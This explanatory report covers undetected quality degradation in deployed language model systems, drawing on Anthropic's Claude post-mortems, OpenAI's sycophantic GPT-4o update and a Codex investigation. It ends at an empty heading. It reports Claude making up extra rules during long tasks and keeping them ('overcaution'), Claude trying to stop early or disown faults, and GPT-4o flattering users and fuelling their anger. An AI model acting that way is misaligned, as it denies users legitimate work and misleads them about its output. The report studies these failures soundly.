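# Evaluating rare-input failures and silent degradation in deployed language model systems

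## Why average scores and uptime checks miss some failures

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly producing what is likely to come next. A deployed language model system, such as a chatbot, coding assistant or customer-service agent, consists of a model and the software and hardware that connect it to users. Operators track how well the system is working mainly through evaluation sets and service monitoring. An evaluation set is a collection of test questions with a way of grading the replies, and it yields a percentage score. Service monitoring automatically records whether the servers are up and how fast they respond. The score and the monitoring records can both look normal while the system gives bad answers to some users.

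A *rare-input failure* mostly affects inputs that make up a small share of traffic, such as requests in a less common language or questions about very long documents. *Silent degradation* is a loss of answer quality that causes no error, crash or alert. Either can occur without the other, since a system can have a rare-input failure from its first day and a degradation can affect every input a little. But the two often coincide, because a change to a system seldom affects all inputs equally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, for instance, describes three changes to a coding assistant that each affected "a different slice of traffic". A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a stated property, such as language, length or kind of task.

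### The arithmetic of an average

An *aggregate score* is one average over a whole evaluation set or over all traffic. Divide the traffic into slices that do not overlap and together cover everything. Write w for the *traffic weight* of a slice, meaning its share of real requests, and a for the accuracy of the system on that slice. The aggregate score A is then

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where the weights add up to 1. Each slice moves the total only in proportion to its weight.

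If a system answers 90% of requests correctly in every slice, and an update cuts accuracy to 50% on a slice with 1% of the traffic, users in that slice will get five times as many wrong answers. Aggregate accuracy will fall by only 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points, from 90.0% to 89.6%. If the same update also raised accuracy on the other 99% of traffic by half a point, the aggregate would rise to about 90.1%, and the release would look like an improvement.

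Average scores can also hide rare failures in systems other than chatbots. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term "hidden stratification" to work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on medical imaging, where a model can have high overall accuracy yet consistently miss a rare but aggressive cancer subtype. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) applies the same reasoning to synthetic research samples, because accuracy over the full sample is a weighted average dominated by the largest groups.

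Dividing a slice's share of all errors by its share of the data gives one measure of the imbalance. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) calls this the disparity ratio and applies it to two systems that inflect Japanese words. Both scored about 98% overall, with their errors clustered in a few infrequent verb classes. In the example above, the damaged slice accounts for 0.5 of the 10.4 percentage points of error after the update. It therefore produces 4.8% of the errors from 1% of the traffic, which gives a ratio of 4.8.

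None of this helps with a slice that nobody has thought to separate. The formula also gives the traffic average only when the weights match real traffic, so evaluators who include extra rare items in a test must reweight the results.

### Chance in a test of 1,000 items

A drop of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from sampling noise in a test of ordinary size.

Suppose an evaluator grades a random sample of 1,000 requests. The score would vary slightly from one such sample to another, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For a test that marks each item right or wrong, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.95 points. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true one, which here means between roughly 88% and 92%. The sample holds about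 ten requests from the damaged slice, so the collapse removes about four correct answers, while random sampling typically changes the total by nine or ten.

Scores on smaller tests are noisier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but ten paraphrases of one question carry less information than ten different questions. Published error bars may well be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

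Suppose the earlier version of a system, the *baseline*, gets 900 of its 1,000 items right and the new version gets 896 of another 1,000. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good. Here it is about 0.77, so roughly three out of four comparisons between equally good systems would show a gap of four items or more. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.77 means that the data fit well with no change, but they also fit well with a real drop of 0.4 percentage points. It does not mean that there is a 77% chance that nothing changed.

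*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. With two separate samples of 1,000 items and the 0.05 threshold, the power to detect a true drop of 0.4 points is about 6%, barely above the test's 5% false alarm rate. Reaching 80% power would take about 90,000 items per version. An evaluator who already suspected the damaged slice and sampled only from it would need about 20 items per version for the same power, because the drop there is 40 points.

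Running both versions on the same items also helps, since some of the noise cancels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended doing this along with a power calculation, and criticized the evaluation literature for largely ignoring how other sciences analyse experiments. Without a power calculation, a "no regression" result is weak evidence that quality held.

### What service monitoring records

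If the evaluation set is too blunt, one might hope that the live service would give some sign of trouble. Most monitoring has a different purpose. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter written for the engineers who keep large services running, names four basic signals:

- latency, the time a request takes;
- traffic, the number of requests;
- errors, the rate of requests that fail;
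- saturation, how close the service is to full capacity.

Much of the error count comes from status codes, the three-digit numbers a web server attaches to its responses, such as 200 for success and 500 for an internal failure. Google also counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, but adds that only end-to-end system tests can detect one. In the same chapter, Google warns against averages with a case similar to the example above. A service with a mean latency of 100 milliseconds can easily take 5 seconds to answer 1% of its requests.

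Monitoring standards for language models add a few measurements to these. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines generative AI metrics that include how long an operation takes, the number of input and output tokens (words or fragments of words), and the time until the first token appears. A fluent wrong answer passes every such check because it arrives with status 200, at normal speed and length. OpenTelemetry also has fields for a quality score, but a separate evaluator has to fill them.

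*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes operational monitoring from functionality monitoring. Operational monitoring checks whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure, while functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended. Only functionality monitoring addresses answer quality, and it requires some measure of a good answer.

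Easily computed substitutes for accuracy, such as coherence and stability, can mislead. In the long conversations studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy fell within the first 20 turns even when the tasks did not get harder. As the model failed, its replies became more alike and still read sensibly. Measures of coherence and stability therefore improved, and an alert for falling coherence would not have gone off.

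It is hard to say how common silent failures are. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, but this figure does not estimate an industry rate because the sample is small, includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, and covers six failure classes, one of which counts as silent by definition. More usefully, the paper distinguishes failures that no signal available to the operator could reveal from those that a check would have caught if someone had installed it. Bajaj attributes most of the deployed-system failures in three of the six classes, including model drift, to such missing checks.

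People can grade a small sample of live replies, but to grade more, operators often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Judges make mistakes too, and their average agreement with people can hide poor performance on particular kinds of input. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a judge setup that passed its overall test but matched the reference preference in only 58 of 154 calls on items about following precise instructions. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an account of one production agent, reports that a daily judge found real regressions but also, because of a sampling fault, reported a truncation that had never happened. The agent's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of its silent failures, and a person using the product caught more problems than any other detector.

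### One request through the layers

Suppose a bank runs an assistant on a model it rents from a provider. A customer writes in Welsh to ask whether cancelling a standing order today will stop tomorrow's payment. Quality can drop at several points between the question and the reply without triggering an error.

A change in the mix of requests, which engineers call input drift, can lower an assistant's average accuracy even if nothing inside the system changes. If the assistant is right on 50% of Welsh requests and 90% of all others, and Welsh grows from 1% to 5% of traffic, average accuracy falls from 89.6% to 88.0%, even though accuracy within each group stays the same.

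The **harness** is the software around the model, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), memory handling and tools. Here it puts the bank's instructions before the question, adds the earlier turns of the conversation and looks up the rules on standing orders. A new line in the system prompt that demands brevity can reduce accuracy, as one did at Anthropic. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a memory-handling fault in a gateway, the software that passes requests on to model providers. Two processes served the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added its own turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the other process's turn. Every request returned status 200. The team noticed only because a benchmark of consistency across long conversations showed unexplained drops under heavy load. In the bank's case, the missing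 turn might be the one where the customer said which account she meant.

The *inference stack* is the hardware and software that run the model. It splits the text into tokens, computes a probability for each candidate next token, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. A routing rule can send some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this initially affected 0.8% of one model's requests. A fault in the code that ranks candidates can also discard the most probable token. In both cases, the customer still receives a complete reply, but its quality is worse.

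**Model weights.** The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine those probabilities. A provider may put a new version behind the same product name, and that version may be better on average but worse in Welsh. The provider may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantisation), or send overflow traffic to a smaller model. People discuss this layer a great deal, but Pandey and Singh, who work at a gateway company and list such changes, found no case documented well enough for their catalogue.

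**Output.** The reply can still be damaged on its way back through the gateway and the harness. In another *FailureAtlas* case, a corrupted index number merged separate tool calls (the model's instructions to other programs) into one malformed instruction. The bank's customer gets a polite sentence in Welsh saying that the payment will stop. The payment will not stop, and nothing in the sentence shows which layer went wrong.

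### What each kind of evidence can establish

Published case reports can establish that a failure happened, and often its mechanism, but not its frequency, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Before running a test, an evaluator can use sampling theory to calculate how small a difference a given number of items can detect, provided the sample is random and the items are independent, but not to identify which slices are failing. A controlled test, in which two versions that differ in only one way answer the same items, can tie a loss of quality to a particular change. Its result holds for the items in the test, and Rao and colleagues caution that controlled tests before release cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Observation of a live system covers those dynamics, but usually without correct answers for comparison and while several things are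 changing at once. An outside observer who has only the replies can show that a model's outputs have shifted, but needs a way to grade them to determine whether they got worse.

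## Two post-mortems of degraded Claude responses

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published two detailed post-mortems of silent degradation in its own products. In a post-mortem, engineers explain what failed, why their checks missed it and what they will change. The September 2025 post-mortem covers three faults in the inference stack, and the April 2026 post-mortem covers three changes to the harness of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Both times, users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes.

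### Three inference faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access directly and through the Amazon and Google clouds. A fault can therefore affect one model on one kind of chip and nothing else.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18%, according to Anthropic.

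About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. This share is much higher than 0.8% because a coding assistant sends many requests in the course of one task. If every request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one bad reply after about 44 requests. At 16%, two requests would nearly be enough. In fact the requests were not independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. For a given number of bad replies, stickiness means that fewer people are affected but each gets more of them.

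Anthropic did not publish a measure of how much worse the misrouted replies were. If misrouting had lowered the accuracy of those replies by 20 points, average accuracy on Sonnet 4 would have dropped by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. An ordinary evaluation could not have detected the smaller drop. A test might have detected the larger one, but only if it ran on the live servers during that hour.

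The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

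Anthropic had admitted to a similar problem in August. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a status notice about a loss of quality in Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Anthropic listed lower intelligence, malformed responses and trouble with tool calls as symptoms, and attributed them to a rollout of the inference stack. The models and dates match the token corruption, although Anthropic does not link the two in its post-mortem. If they are the same fault, it continued on Sonnet 4 for about five days after Anthropic had removed it from Opus 4.1.

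### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault was in the code that picks each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the system should always pick the most probable token. At other settings, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which excludes nonsensical continuations. The code ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999), and picks one of those at random.

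The ranking is slow because each model is spread over tens of chips, and each chip holds only part of the list. The *top-k* operation returns the k most probable tokens. Anthropic used an approximate version that runs faster but may make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where mistakes should be harmless.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and deployed a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between two number formats. The models compute probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven. To save time, the compiler (which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip) may convert some operations to fp32 and leave others in bf16.

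This can remove even the most likely token. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this token has a probability of 0.4103, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4102. One operation computes the highest probability in fp32 and gets 0.4103. The next operation keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least 0.4103, so it removes the most likely token.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation. This operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Without the workaround, the most probable token could again go missing, and the system would continue from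 a less probable one.

The bug was hard to study because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An evaluation at one batch size could pass while live traffic at another failed. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. On 12 September it also reversed the change for Opus 3, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug on that model. It then switched to exact top-k and moved some other operations to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

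Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers try the system by hand, and deploys first to a small "canary" group. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. The evaluations were noisy. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can write a syntax error, read the error message, fix the line and still get full marks on a test of the finished program. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

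### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The faults of 2026 did not reach people who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' programs.

The earliest change was deliberate. Claude Code has a setting for reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts. The default had been high, but some users waited so long that the screen seemed frozen, and on 4 March Anthropic lowered it to medium. In internal tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the loss acceptable. Anthropic has not broken that loss down by type of task, and a slight average loss could well have been a large one on difficult work. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, and most users left the setting alone. After users complained that Claude Code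 had become less intelligent, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles idle sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model has access to the reasons for its edits. It also caches a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After a period of inactivity the cached copy expires, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour.

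Once a session had been idle for an hour, the code instead deleted older reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. The model still had its edits and tool calls but not the reasons for them, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The deletions also made each request miss the cache, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too fast.

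The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments helped conceal it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the root cause. It later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, which found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with the related code repositories, but not on Opus 4.6. Anthropic already knew the change was bad when it ran this test, and it does not report a false alarm rate.

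Anthropic calls the stale session a "corner case", but Willison had 11 open when he read the post-mortem, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recently started ones. One developer's habits do not establish what share of traffic comes from stale sessions, but they show how an input that testers seldom try can be common among heavy users.

The last change added a line to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so for its launch on 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the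 line on 20 April.

Anthropic does not name that evaluation, give its size or say whether 3% means percentage points. The size matters because a test on two separate samples of 1,000 items would detect a true fall from 90% to 87% only a little more than half the time. Running both prompts on the same items would usually do better. The number of evaluations also matters, because out of 20, one on average would cross the usual significance threshold by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models lost 3%, although they were tested on the same items.

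| Fault | Slice affected | Duration | What testing missed it, and why | What exposed it | Remedy promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting to long-context servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September 2025; the fix reached every platform by 18 September | Benchmarks and canary releases; evaluations did not run continuously on live servers | User reports, which spiked on 29 August | Continuous evaluations on production systems |
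| Corrupted tokens | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's TPU servers | 25 to 28 August 2025 (Opus); 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet 4) | Benchmarks and spot checks; Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes | Not stated for this fault; user reports prompted the wider investigation | Deployment tests for unexpected characters |
| Top-k bug | Haiku 3.5; probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025 (Haiku 3.5); to 12 September (Opus 3) | Noisy evaluations; the bug appeared only at some batch sizes, and a workaround had hidden it | Engineers saw it on Haiku 3.5; user reports pointed to Opus 3 | Exact top-k, higher precision, more sensitive evaluations |
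| Lower default effort | Claude Code users on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Internal evaluations showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed | User complaints | Longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that may cost intelligence |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | Sessions once idle for over an hour, on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Code review, automated tests and staff use; testers seldom met stale sessions, and two experiments hid the bug | User reports | More staff on the public version; automated code review with more context |
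| Length limit in the system prompt | Claude Code users on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Weeks of internal evaluations; the set was too narrow | Line-by-line removal tests on a broader set | A broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change |

User complaints prompted both investigations. Broader testing revealed the harm from the length limit, but Anthropic ran those tests because it was already looking into complaints.

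### Telling real complaints from ordinary variation

Complaints are an unreliable way to detect a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a service ordinarily receives 1,000 independent negative reports a day. The daily count would typically vary by about √1,000, or 32, by chance. A fault that makes people five times as likely to complain would add 640 reports a day if it affected 16% of requests, but only 32, which is within ordinary variation, if it affected 0.8%.

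The numbers are made up, but the events of 2025 followed this pattern. Anthropic could not distinguish the reports of early August from the usual variation in feedback, whereas those of 29 August formed an obvious spike. A steady excess of 32 reports a day would become visible over a month if the background rate were constant, but complaints also rise as the number of users grows, after a new release, or when one widely shared complaint prompts others. Even after the spike, Anthropic at first failed to connect it with a load-balancing change that seemed routine.

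The wording of a complaint often does little to show whether a model has degraded. In April 2026, Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quoted one user who found the tool slow, another who found it superficial, and a third who could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened it or he had put too many tasks into one conversation. Thai characters in an English reply are a better clue, because ordinary variation does not produce them. Anthropic says that users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults of 2026.

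Complaints about degraded models often seem to be unfounded, which is why Willison thought the August 2025 notice worth recording. He gives no count, and nobody appears to have measured the proportion. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes an earlier case from the second half of 2023, when users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" and OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release.

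In spring 2026, Anthropic's developer account truthfully announced that the models had not regressed. The weights had not changed, but people who used Claude Code still got worse work from it. A provider can call a complaint unfounded only if it has also checked the inference stack and the harness in the user's configuration.

### The analysis of 6,852 session files

One group of users tried to measure the degradation rather than rely on impressions. In early April 2026, before the post-mortem, Stella Laurenzo filed an analysis of Claude Code logs on GitHub. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik had done the data analysis, and the logs came from work on a compiler called IREE. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Vanik posted on GitHub, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30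 January to 1 April.

Its central measure is the number of times Claude read a file per edit. The ratio was 6.6 up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Users interrupted Claude 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 11.4 times in the last. These changes are large, and the counts do not depend on anyone's opinion of the answers.

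The analysis's explanation for them is weaker. It connects the loss of quality with a change in early March, when Anthropic began hiding the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. The analysis's own estimates also give reason to doubt that hiding the reasoning was the cause, because reasoning had already shortened by an estimated 67% in late February, before Anthropic hid any of it. The estimates for hidden reasoning are based on the length of a signature attached to each block, which closely tracked the length of the text where both were visible (a correlation of 0.971).

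The post-mortem supports the users' general claim that Claude Code got worse in March. A lower effort setting also means less reasoning, so it could explain part of the change after 4 March. It does not explain the February drop in the read-to-edit ratio, which fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, more than two weeks before the first change that Anthropic has confirmed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the symptoms in the logs closely match all three of Anthropic's causes. But the length limit cannot have caused any of those symptoms, because it came two weeks after the logs end, and the logs include only the first week of the deletion bug.

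Several other things also changed in February and March. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and a new model may read and edit in different proportions. The users went from running one to three sessions at a time to running between five and more than ten, across ten projects. The baseline is also small, since the published percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with nearly 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Within the good period, the weekly ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 5.2. Some logs are probably missing, because the analysis lists 5,608 user prompts for February but only 1,498 requests to the model, and a prompt normally needs at least one request.

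A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or disown a fault fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But its author wrote it in response to that behaviour and added each phrase after an incident, so the lack of earlier detections is only weak evidence that the behaviour was new. According to benvanik, Claude wrote the text of the analysis, and it contains errors. For example, it names 5 pm as the hour with the least reasoning, at 423 characters, but gives a lower figure, 373, for 7 pm, which it ranks second worst.

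The logs are good evidence that these users' sessions changed. To find out whether the product had changed, someone would have had to give the old and new versions the same tasks.

### The provider's own account

Nearly everything known about the causes of the six faults comes from Anthropic. Only the company can see its routing records, its internal evaluations and how many sessions ran into each bug, and no outside body appears to have audited either post-mortem. The technical detail and the admission of mistakes that users could not have discovered make the accounts credible. However, Anthropic chose what to disclose, and the 2026 post-mortem includes no figures for the share of traffic affected.

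Public statements made during an investigation can also be incomplete. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved bugs, and the company said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the two bugs. The post-mortem of 17 September listed the corrupted tokens as a third bug.

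Users dispute parts of the 2026 account. InfoQ reports a claim on Reddit that the length instructions stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ treats this as confirmed and says the success of the user's workaround supports Anthropic's diagnosis. One person's workaround, without a comparison run, is weak evidence for either the claim or the diagnosis. Other users objected that Claude Code gives some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model, which users can see only in detailed logs and which the post-mortem does not cover. A commenter on Hacker News suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money rather than to shorten waits. Anthropic told *Fortune* that computing capacity was a constraint across the industry, but outsiders cannot check its motive.

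Anthropic's assurances about intent also do not rule out deliberate degradation later. In 2025 it said that it never reduced quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in April 2026 it said, "We never intentionally degrade our models." In June it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that deliberately made the model less effective at developing other advanced language models. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the system card, the technical document issued with the model, which stated that users would not be able to see these safeguards at work. After protests, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong trade-off" (Mint, *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*) and promised to make the safeguards visible. The April statement could still have been true when it was made, but a later loss of quality in one slice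 could be intentional.

Anthropic appears to have published no third post-mortem of this kind by early December 2026, although complaints have continued. Its status notice of 27 November, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), concerns a rise in failed requests, which ordinary monitoring can detect. That same week, developers accused Claude of sabotaging machine learning research. According to Pearl's *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026), Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company does not degrade answers about such research when serving them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

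Some of the developers cited Claude's admission of a mistake as proof. Breunig argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. That objection also applies to the session-log analysis, which counted the errors Claude admitted to. Arbus attributed other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has seen this in more than one model and in its own work, and until a later version corrects the problem, it advises users to ask Claude to review the rules it has set itself. Arbus gave no date for the correction.

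## Reported failures in other models and in agent software

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Most of Anthropic's faults went undetected because the tests were too noisy or too narrow, whereas OpenAI's tests did detect a difference, but the results favoured the update.

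### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. The April update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

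Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed test sets instead of live users, on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in its release process measured it. The company released the new version because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable, despite the testers' impressions.

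A bigger A/B test would probably not have caught the problem, because adding users reduces noise without changing what the test measures. Thumbs ratings were part of both the test and the new training signal, so a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would tend to do well on the test. OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. It needed a measure of answer quality that did not depend on whether the user liked the answer.

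The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

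OpenAI did not say how much more sycophantic the model had become, or in which kinds of conversation. It did say that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Flattery can do more harm in those conversations than in a question about a spreadsheet, and an average of all users' ratings does not separate the two. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to announce subtle updates, which it had not done this time. Willison had criticised the company's first statement as "relatively thin", but *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) compared the second to a good outage post-mortem.

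### The Codex investigation

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that neither the staff's own use of Codex nor the main product metrics gave immediate evidence of a problem.

His team moved all OpenAI employees onto the setup that customers use and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn on parts of a program for some users. It also extended the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that served the conversation. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, while a separate group spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

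The engineers found several smaller problems, including older hardware, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They built statistical models that related hourly user retention to the hardware, program version, operating system, time of day and other properties of each request. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, which showed slightly worse performance on some older machines. The retention data gave this some support, and the team removed the machines. The evaluations are the stronger evidence, since users stop working for many reasons.

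Another problem was compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Average quality could therefore have dropped through input drift alone. The team changed the code to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

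A third problem was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens the model can choose so that its output follows a required format. Some replies switched language mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. According to Tibo, the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found reports of the model deleting and re-creating a file after failing to edit it, which could lose the file if something interrupted the second step.

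The investigation also ruled out several possible causes, including recent changes to the prompts, web search, and two extra newline characters in each request. But Tibo gives no figures for the effects of old hardware or compaction, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the dissatisfaction these two problems explain.

The investigation also missed a regression. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates it to a release on 1 October 2025, a month before Tibo's report. Commands that Codex ran could receive different environment variables (settings that one program passes to another) from those in the user's own shell. Fitch says that Codex then fell back to another way of working with no obvious error, and only in release builds with certain environment layouts. He reported the bug on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. Tibo's team had run evaluations on every version of the program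 from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first affected version. Their test machines may not have had the layouts that triggered the bug. This is Fitch's own account, and it does not establish that the regression caused many of the autumn's complaints.

### Shorter disclosures in 2026

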